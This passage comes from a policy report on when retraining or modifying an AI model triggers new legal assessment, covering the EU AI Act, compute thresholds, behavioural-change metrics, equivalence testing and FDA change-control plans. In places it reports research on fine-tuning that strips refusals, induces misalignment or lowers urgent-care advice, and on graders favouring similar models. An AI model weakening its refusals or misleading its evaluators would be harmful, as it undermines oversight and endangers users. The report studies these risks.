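| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | No | Yes, if results shift between groups | Not substantial if planned and within the assessed limits |
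| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | No | Yes | Depends on whether the vendor assessed those settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | No | Yes, because accuracy changes significantly | Substantial unless planned |

Moving a system from recruitment to promotion decisions is the clearest case of a new purpose because the Act lists the two as separate high-risk uses. Extending it to recruit for other jobs stays within one listed use, and CERRE wants guidance on how far a purpose can expand before it counts as new.

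Routine retraining could affect compliance with the rules on bias even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the tool shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women before retraining, and 32 and 24 per cent afterwards. The gap has grown from three percentage points to eight. The Act does not say how large a shift must be to affect compliance.

Changing the scoring weights involves no training, and the vendor's interface allows it, so the retailer might reasonably assume that every available setting was safe to use. If the vendor assessed only some of those settings, the retailer could become the provider of a tool whose training data it has never seen.

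Much therefore depends on how broadly the vendor defined the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves room for later changes, whereas the retailer may end up paying for another assessment if the first was narrow.

A planned change can still cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's risk scores. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the update also changes the scores the second system receives, and may take them outside the range on which that system was validated. The second system's alarms could then become less reliable even though the system itself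 hasn't changed.

AI agents raise a similar problem because their behaviour can change without any training when they accumulate memories or gain new tools. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

### A new purpose without any retraining

Article 25 also covers systems that were not originally high-risk. A company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to a CV-filtering program becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

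Lawyers and economists disagree about whether less deliberate uses make someone a provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that an HR department becomes a provider as soon as it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. CERRE finds the answer less clear when HR staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. The two positions are compatible if summarising a CV is only preparation and screening is part of the decision, but comparing candidates' skills could easily be either.

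### The missing guidelines

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. According to CERRE, they were still forthcoming in June 2026, and there is no clear sign that they have appeared since. Draft guidelines from May cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on compliance duties would follow.

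The best available hint is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products and software, which defines substantial modification in almost the same way. CERRE explains that the draft's test is whether a software update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new ways to attack the product and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. An update that only fixes a security flaw would normally not count as a substantial modification, but one that lets a program accept commands over the internet might.

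This approach would work fairly well for the recruitment tool. The vendor would ask whether the replacement model creates a risk that the original assessment did not cover, not how much of the software has changed. But the AI Act covers more than cybersecurity, and the draft would not help the vendor decide how much bias is acceptable.

CERRE wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and to keep routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, and a narrow test would save such companies money, though CERRE is responsible for its own conclusions. As a safeguard, CERRE also suggests that authorities could require a periodic check on whether many small updates, each harmless on its own, have together become a substantial modification.

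The guidelines would also need to say when an update is no longer in development. Companies often send some users' requests to a new version and compare the results with the old version's. CERRE points out that this could count either as development work, which is largely exempt, or as putting a modified system into use. High-risk systems have a regulated route for testing in real-world conditions, but general-purpose models have no equivalent.

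### A general-purpose model keeps its identity

The European Commission takes almost the opposite approach to general-purpose models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Under them, it remains the same model whatever the provider does to it after that, before or after release, including fine-tuning, merging weights and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

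Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final text with the earlier draft, stresses that the computing threshold for new models applies only to companies other than the original provider. A provider's own retraining, however extensive, can never create a new model.

Providers of models with systemic risk must still assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. But "the model", in this broad sense, can include many different sets of weights. If the British institute tests a checkpoint in March and the developer fine-tunes it in April, EU law treats both versions as one model.

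The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They may also not be the latest version. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's text. The 2026 date is probably a mistake, but a revision could have changed some of the details.

### When another firm becomes the provider

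A firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original model.

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with a simple formula:

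C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

A third of this is 2.4 × 10^23. If a company fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, it uses about:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

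This is 1/500,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the company would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original training data. The guidelines let providers estimate compute to within 30 per cent, which might matter to a firm near the threshold but not to one doing ordinary fine-tuning.

If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original developer used, it must use a third of the legal threshold for the type of model. The table shows the effect for the model above and for a hypothetical larger one.

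| Original model | Original training compute | Limit if the modifier knows this | Limit if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In both examples, the rule is stricter for a firm that lacks the information. Developers of frontier models often keep their training compute secret, so the lower limit could apply to many of their customers, though few would come close to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

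It can also be unclear who is modifying the model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service, because the developer may keep control of the weights. Under the guidelines, this control may be important, but the answer depends on the individual case. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that later answers from the Commission also refer to operational control.

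For most models, a firm that crosses the threshold must document its modification and the data it used, but not the whole model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and evaluate and reduce those risks.

### Does compute measure the right thing?

Hacker and Holweg object that small amounts of training can do great harm. A firm could fine-tune a model on hate speech and stay far below the one-third threshold. The experiments in the previous section support the general point. Some changes use no training compute, such as giving a model access to documents from a nuclear regulator or instructing it to deceive users.

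The Commission defends the rule on the grounds that it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, and that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. Measuring the modification as a share of the original compute also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

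The better defence of a compute threshold is that it is predictable. A small company can calculate its training compute in an afternoon and know whether it has become a provider. If the rule depended instead on whether the model had become more dangerous, the company would have to run a broad set of safety tests before it knew whether the law required them. Many firms that fine-tune models could not run those tests well.

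The Commission's reasoning also implies that the original provider should consider smaller modifications, because it can be expected to foresee many of them if only very large changes are unforeseeable. The developer of an open model with systemic risk could, for example, fine-tune it on harmful data before release to see how easily its safeguards fail. This answers part of the objection for the most capable models, but not for models below the systemic-risk threshold, whose providers have no duty to run such tests.

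The rule has gaps even if compute is a good measure. Suppose three firms modify a model in turn, and each uses 30 per cent of the compute used to train the version it received. The final model has had about 2.2 times the original training compute, but none of the firms has exceeded the one-third threshold.

A similar gap exists at the threshold for systemic risk. If a firm takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the firm has added only 22 per cent of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg praised a clause in the Commission's earlier draft that would have made this firm a provider, but the final guidelines omit it. The Commission could still treat such a firm as a provider, since the one-third rule is only an indicator, but the firm could not easily predict that.

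Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a "consequence scan". The firm modifying the model would consider what could go wrong, how severe and likely each failure would be, and how easy it would be to detect. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the firm would become a provider even if it had used little compute. Retraining on ordinary industrial data would usually pass the scan, while retraining on data full of hate speech would not.

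Scanning the training data would catch the deliberate cases, which are probably the easiest to recognise, but it might miss stranger ones. In one experiment, training on number sequences made a model misaligned, and a firm that scanned those sequences would have seen only harmless numbers. A scan also relies on the judgement of a company that benefits from a favourable answer, so regulators would need to check some of the scans themselves.

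### Dividing the work between developer and modifier

Hacker and Holweg also propose that the original developer test the base model with standard benchmarks and that the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for medical notes knows more about its patients than the developer does, but much less about how the model was built.

Under the proposal, developers would keep a copy of the base model. If the hospital's version later gives dangerous advice, testers can put the same questions to the original. A safe answer from the original would suggest that the modification caused the problem. The proposal also includes a public database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small firms.

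EU law provides for some of this cooperation, but CERRE found several gaps. The Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change. A provider can avoid its duty to help new providers by clearly forbidding customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. But suppliers of components for high-risk systems have a separate duty to help that has no such exception, and it is unclear which rule prevails when both could apply.

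### When the Code of Practice requires a new risk assessment

The Code of Practice partly fills the gap left by the rule that a retrained model is still the same model. Developers that sign its safety chapter must give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation.

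The Code's examples of what can require an update include further training that materially changes what a model can do or tends to do, new tools, more computing power for the model to use when answering, new kinds of use, and serious incidents. Better evaluation methods can also require an update, even if the model has not changed. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

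For their most capable models, developers must normally update the report at least every six months. They can skip an update if, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

The Code would require a new assessment before release if the developer's April fine-tuning substantially improved the model's hacking skills, but probably not if it only made the answers shorter. This distinction is more sensible than one based on compute. However, the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and the AI Office may learn of a mistake only after the release.

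### American states and developers' own rules

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified," but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. California can hold each company to the rule it publishes, but two companies could treat the same amount of retraining differently.

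The law counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it seems to cover only developers that have used, or plan to use, that much compute themselves. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model on a small dataset would therefore not have to report, and the EU's one-third rule would not apply to it either.

New York's amended RAISE Act appears to use the same trigger as California's law. Under Illinois' SB 315, an outside auditor would probably notice that a developer had not re-tested an updated model only if the developer had promised to re-test it.

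Developers have tried several triggers for reassessing a model in their own policies. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since rewritten, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in training techniques. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

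The time limits matter more than the compute multiples for a model already in use. A developer could release small updates for years without quadrupling the compute, but it would reach the time limit within a few months. A certificate could also expire after a fixed period.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 relied less on fixed numbers. It covered incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how people could use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. But the company could notice an unexpected gain only if it had already done some testing on the update. All three policies focused on gains in capability, so an update that weakened a model's refusals without making it more capable might not have triggered a full evaluation.

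## How can the size of a change in behaviour be measured?

An assessor can compare what two versions of a model can do, or how they answer the same questions. Both methods give a number, but someone still has to decide how large a change is acceptable. To show that a retrained model has stayed much the same, the assessor needs an equivalence test instead of the usual statistical test for a difference.

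In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) asked when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as new under the AI Act. The study is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. According to the centre's announcement of the collection, this work informed the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines nevertheless adopted the one-third compute rule as their indicator. Behavioural measures could still help in cases where compute is a poor indicator, and could help an assessor decide whether old findings apply to a new version.

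### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile gives a model a level in each of several broad domains. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a companion study from the Joint Research Centre (2025), proposes four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It recommends a collection of more than 16,000 test questions, which a language model has rated for difficulty in each domain.

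A model's level in a domain is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If it solves 70 per cent of the level 3 questions and 30 per cent of the level 4 questions, its level is about 3.5. When measuring one domain, the assessor leaves out questions that are harder in another domain, so that poor reading, for example, is less likely to lower a model's measured level in arithmetic.

Suppose a model's profile is (3.0, 3.5, 2.8, 4.0) before retraining and (3.0, 3.6, 2.8, 4.9) afterwards. One way to measure the change is to add up the absolute differences, which ignore whether a level rose or fell:

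|3.0 − 3.0| + |3.5 − 3.6| + |2.8 − 2.8| + |4.0 − 4.9| = 1.0

Another method is to take only the largest single difference, which here is 0.9 in reasoning. The companion study suggests calibrating the scale so that one person in 10,000 could solve a level 4 question. About one person in 80,000 could then solve a level 4.9 question. Nobody could test enough people to check the highest levels directly, so researchers would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

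Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it accumulates over successive changes. If one update raises comprehension by 0.6 and the next raises reasoning by 0.6, the sum grows from 0.6 to 1.2, while the largest difference stays at 0.6. A developer could therefore make several substantial changes without exceeding a limit on the largest difference. The sum grows like this only if the updates affect different domains or move the same domain in the same direction. An update that reverses an earlier one correctly lowers the sum.

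The sum doesn't show how the change is spread across domains. A total of 1.0 could mean a rise of 0.25 in every domain or a rise of 1.0 in just one, and a government might worry much more about the second case. The government could set a limit on each measure.

Chance also inflates the sum, because absolute differences can't cancel out. If measurement error alone gives each of the four differences a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum for an unchanged model would average about 0.32. An assessor would need to test the original model twice to learn how much change to expect from chance.

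### Comparing answers question by question

Two versions can have the same profile and still answer many questions differently. To measure this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed for multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

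A score of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means perfect agreement. The score adjusts for accuracy because accurate models often agree simply by both being right.

Take two versions that are each 80 per cent accurate on questions with four options and choose the same option on 90 per cent of them. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of questions. Both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, and would pick the same one of the three wrong options in a third of those cases. Chance agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and:

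CAPA = (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

If both versions were only 50 per cent accurate, the same 90 per cent agreement would give about 0.85, because they would agree less often by chance.

In the first example, retraining may have corrected five answers in every hundred and made five correct ones wrong. Accuracy would stay at 80 per cent, but a customer who relied on the five that became wrong would notice.

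The example uses a simplified version of CAPA, based only on the option each model chooses. The full version uses the probability a model gives to every option, so it can detect a loss of confidence even when the choice stays the same. But it can give an unchanged model a low score. If a model gave the right option a probability of 80 per cent on every question and split the rest evenly among the other options, it would score 0 against an identical copy of itself. A regulator would therefore have to compare the updated model's score against the original with the original's score against itself.

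Goel and colleagues originally used CAPA to study models that grade other models. All nine graders they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. So a retrained model could score lower because it had become less like its automated grader, even if its answers were no worse.

They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that continues, two unrelated frontier models might agree closely enough to be mistaken for versions of the same model.

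Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models. CAPA depends heavily on the questions chosen, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of them. But they acknowledge that a profile may miss an improvement in a few specific tasks. If Canada wants to know whether retraining has changed a model's answers about cyberattacks, it would learn more from a set of questions on that subject than from the four broad domains.

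### Estimating the change from the training

Testing every modified model is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are facts about the modification that might predict its effect. These include the modification's cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights changed.

No single proxy works for every kind of modification. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, can alter its behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as using no training data and no meaningful compute. Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much change they produce for the same compute. Removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, so the purpose of the modification matters too.

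Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments on one method at a time. For quantisation, researchers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how far each model's profile moved. If the number of bits predicted the movement well, a regulator could turn its limit on behavioural change into a limit on bits. Suppose the limit was a total difference of 1.0, and the profiles of 8-bit versions never moved by more than 0.2, while those of some 4-bit versions moved by 1.3. Developers could then use 8 bits without testing the profile again, but would have to retest it if they used 4.

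The study describes this protocol but does not carry it out. It also suggests models for the quantisation experiment, such as GPT-2 from 2019, that are so old and small that regulators would have to repeat the work on newer ones.

Even good experiments would give only a prediction. A developer seeking approval for future fine-tuning might want to guarantee that a given amount of it could never change behaviour by more than a set limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can provide such a guarantee and doubt that one will appear soon, because the effect of training depends on data that nobody has seen yet.

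### What a capability profile leaves out

A model may keep its capabilities but stop refusing harmful requests, as some did in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. Its profile would hardly change, although the model had become more dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring propensities to future work.

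*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring propensities, such as risk aversion. More of a capability normally helps, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. In one example, a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option pays most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. Each question therefore has a range of risk aversion within which a model is likely to answer well, and the method estimates a model's level from its answers to many such questions.

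The method found large differences between models. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78 on a scale where negative numbers mean risk-seeking. But predictions of success improved only slightly when they used propensities as well as capabilities. On benchmarks the prediction model had not seen, a standard measure of its accuracy rose by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

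The four propensities tested were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Tests of these propensities would not detect that a model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides test material for further traits.

A regulator can act before there is a complete theory of propensities. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability measures to identify models with systemic risk. An assessor could apply both kinds of measure to a retrained model and set separate limits for each.

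### A measured fall in urgent-care advice

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, give an example of evidence about one behaviour. They fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice that played down symptoms. They described 93 urgent medical situations to the original and retrained models and searched the answers for phrases recommending immediate help.

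The share of answers with such a recommendation fell from 29.0 per cent (27 answers) to 10.8 per cent (10 answers). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Ciaperoni and colleagues had set 10 points as the threshold for a change that mattered. The result is therefore good evidence that the rate fell, but slightly weaker evidence that it fell by more than 10 points.

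A control version trained with the same settings on correct advice had a rate of 36.6 per cent. A limit on compute would have treated the two retrained versions alike, although one recommended urgent care more than three times as often as the other.

The experiment can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such harm, because the researchers chose harmful data. The model also gave poor medical advice before it was fine-tuned. But the effect isn't confined to tiny models, since Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same tests fell from 46.2 to 2.2 per cent after training on bad advice.

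Ciaperoni and colleagues summarise their findings in a "transition report", which records both versions, the test, the size of the change and the remaining doubts. They present it as evidence for deciding whether an update is a substantial modification. The AI Act sets no numerical limit for this. If the model were part of a high-risk medical system, a regulator would still have to apply the legal test, but the provider would find it hard to claim that nothing important had happened when the report showed the size of the change.

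The researchers argue that such a report should also explain the change. When they replaced the retrained model's activity in one internal layer with the original model's, the rate recovered to 22.6 per cent, which suggests that the layer was partly responsible for the fall. An explanation like this could help a developer repair the model or anticipate similar failures. The measured fall alone may be enough to decide whether to require a new assessment.

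### Showing that two versions are equivalent

This experiment was too small to show whether correct advice left the control version's behaviour unchanged. The control's rate was 7.5 points higher than the original's, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so a large change can't be ruled out. A common mistake is to treat a difference like this as no change because it is not statistically significant.

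*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sums up the problem as "Detection is not certification". An ordinary test checks for evidence of a difference, and with few enough test cases it will rarely find any. An equivalence test instead assumes that the versions differ by at least a margin chosen in advance, and the assessor must show that the new version is neither worse nor better by that much. The usual method, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

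Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests before retraining and 88 per cent afterwards, and the margin is 5 percentage points either way. The table shows how the number of requests affects both kinds of test if each version receives a separate sample.

| Requests per version | 90% interval for the change, in points | Ordinary test at the 5% level | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
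| 100 | −9.3 to +5.3 | No difference found | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −4.3 to +0.3 | No difference found | Yes |
| 10,000 | −2.7 to −1.3 | Difference found | Yes |

With 100 requests, a developer could truthfully report finding no significant difference, even though refusals might have fallen by 9 points. An ordinary test therefore gives the developer a reason to test less, whereas an equivalence test gives it a reason to test more, because it must collect enough evidence to show that any change is within a set margin. If both versions really refused 90 per cent of requests, the developer would need about 620 requests per version for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 1,700 for a margin of 3 points. Giving both versions the same requests and comparing the results in pairs would usually reduce these numbers.

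The last row shows that a difference can be statistically clear but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, four models had detectable differences between the languages, but these were at most 4.8 points. All 12 models that scored well enough to compare were equivalent within the chosen 10-point margin.

The choice of margin can decide whether two systems count as equivalent. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one AI setup matched GPT-5.2 within 5 points, but it matched Claude Opus 4.6 only when the researchers widened the margin to 7. If developers could choose the margin after seeing the results, they could make almost any two versions count as equivalent.

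Researchers often choose a margin for reasons that would not suit a regulator. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a margin of 5 points by the much larger gap, of 30 to 48 points, between its groups of models. This is reasonable for choosing which model to use, but for urgent-care advice, a fall of 5 points could mean that in five more of every hundred emergencies, the person is not told to seek help. The margin there should depend on how much harm that would do. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that the data support instead of using a fixed one, so governments with different tolerances could use the same figure.

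For a model already in use, continuous comparison may take fewer resources than repeated large tests. The method in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) sends the same prompts, one at a time, to both versions of a model, scores the answers, and raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that the difference exceeds a set tolerance. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the versions are equivalent, particularly after only a few prompts.

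The assessor must also compare each update with the certified version, not just with the previous update. If three updates in a row each lower the refusal rate by 4 percentage points, each could pass a 5-point test against its predecessor, even though the rate would have fallen 12 points since certification.

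## Can changes be approved in advance, or only the changed parts re-tested?

Regulators already approve some future changes to AI medical devices in advance, and certifiers of security products and vehicles re-examine only what an update affects. Neither approach fits a retrained frontier model well, because nobody can list all the effects of further training beforehand or show which behaviour it left unchanged. A plan agreed in advance could still specify which tests must follow each update and which results require a full evaluation.

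### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before selling a medical device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change, so a company that improves its software twice a year might need two new applications a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA suggested an alternative in 2019, called the predetermined change control plan, and Congress authorised it in 2022. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

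The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the agency kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it for a new brand of scanner.

The first part describes the planned modifications. The company would name the new scanner, state how well the software must perform on its scans, and say whether the update will be automatic. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. A promise to "improve the model with new data" would be too vague.

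The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark in advance, such as finding at least 90 per cent of strokes on the new scans. The test data must not be used in training and should generally come from different hospitals.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks. Here, one risk is that the software gets worse on scans from older machines, so the protocol should include tests on those scans too.

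If the retrained software finds only 87 per cent of strokes, the company can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the devices or seek a court order. Lowering the pass mark to 85 per cent would change the plan, which normally requires a new application.

### An update to a lung scan program

Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors can use it before deciding on a biopsy, which carries risks. The first version used only the scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maker used its plan to add a second model, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

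They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Patients without it whom the software ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | −0.5 to +3.7 |

Under the plan, the company had to show that the second version did not score 10 or more percentage points below the first on either measure. The second version also had to meet the original minimums of 30 per cent on the first measure and 80 per cent on the second. It passed, although the improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

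The 10-point margin was wide. The first version detected 34 of the 83 patients with the disease. A fall of 10 points would reduce that to about 26, so the software would miss nearly a quarter of the cases it used to detect.

Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fairer, because differences between patients could not explain a difference in results. But if the company tests a third and a fourth version on them, it may select versions that suit these 300 people better than patients in general. Some of the researchers work for the company, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

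### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, but studies disagree on the share. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4 per cent. Eglovitch (2026) reports these figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent.

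A third count conflicts with the second. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identifies 34 radiology devices cleared with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024, but the study of that year found 15. Inconsistent FDA records may partly explain the conflict, since the agency's database and published summaries differed on 9 of the 34 devices.

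Low use doesn't necessarily mean that the plans work badly, because a company that never intends to retrain its model has little need for one. *AEGIS* reports that more than 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock the model after authorisation. Dabek and colleagues still consider the low use a missed opportunity and suspect that there are unidentified barriers.

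Public information about the existing plans is often limited. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 per cent of plans publicly reported all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. In the radiology study, none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may include both, but a foreign regulator would need to see them before relying on them.

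### Principles shared by three regulators

American, Canadian and British regulators have agreed on what such a plan should look like, which is a rare case of cross-border alignment on changes to AI. The five principles in FDA, Health Canada and MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023) are that a plan should:

- cover specific changes within the device's original purpose, with a way to stop or reverse a change that fails
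- manage risk, including the cumulative effect of several changes
- rest on evidence about the device before and after each change
- keep users informed about changes and performance
- apply throughout the product's life

The British government's page for the FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles states that they "help to ensure alignment" between the three jurisdictions. But the principles allow each regulator to implement plans differently, and none has promised to accept a plan because another has approved it. The maker of the stroke software could use the same protocol and evidence in all three countries, but it would still need a separate decision from each regulator.

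Sources differ on whether a plan can cover changes to a device's intended use. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) counts slight adaptations of the intended use as acceptable, while the three regulators' first principle keeps changes within the original use.

The EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes is vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the planning must be, and treats the FDA's system as the most developed model. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* reports that EU guidance on medical devices now includes similar plans, and that an international forum of regulators is preparing its own.

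### Re-testing only what changed

CERRE explains that the Blue Guide allows partial re-testing. A substantially modified product needs a new assessment, but that assessment need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. For example, a company that replaces a lift's control software would re-test whether the lift stops safely, but not whether the cabin walls are strong enough. Whoever makes the change must show which parts of the old documentation still apply.

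Common Criteria has a more formal procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor of a certified firewall writes an impact analysis report, which lists the changes since certification and their effect on the evidence behind the certificate. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

New wording in the firewall's menus would normally be a minor change, so the certification body could extend the certificate to the new version without another full evaluation. A new encryption method would normally be a major change, and a laboratory would have to re-evaluate the firewall, reusing earlier results where possible. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one.

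When the certification body accepts a minor change, it doesn't check whether the firewall can resist attacks invented since the original evaluation. A vendor can request a separate reassessment for that, even if the product hasn't changed.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for vehicles. An authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine and record whether it affects anything the authorities have approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the old approval or require a new one. An update that only adds new maps would not normally need to go back to the authority.

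The regulation also gives approved software an identification number, so inspectors can check which version a car is running. If an update over the internet fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

### Why neither route fits a retrained frontier model

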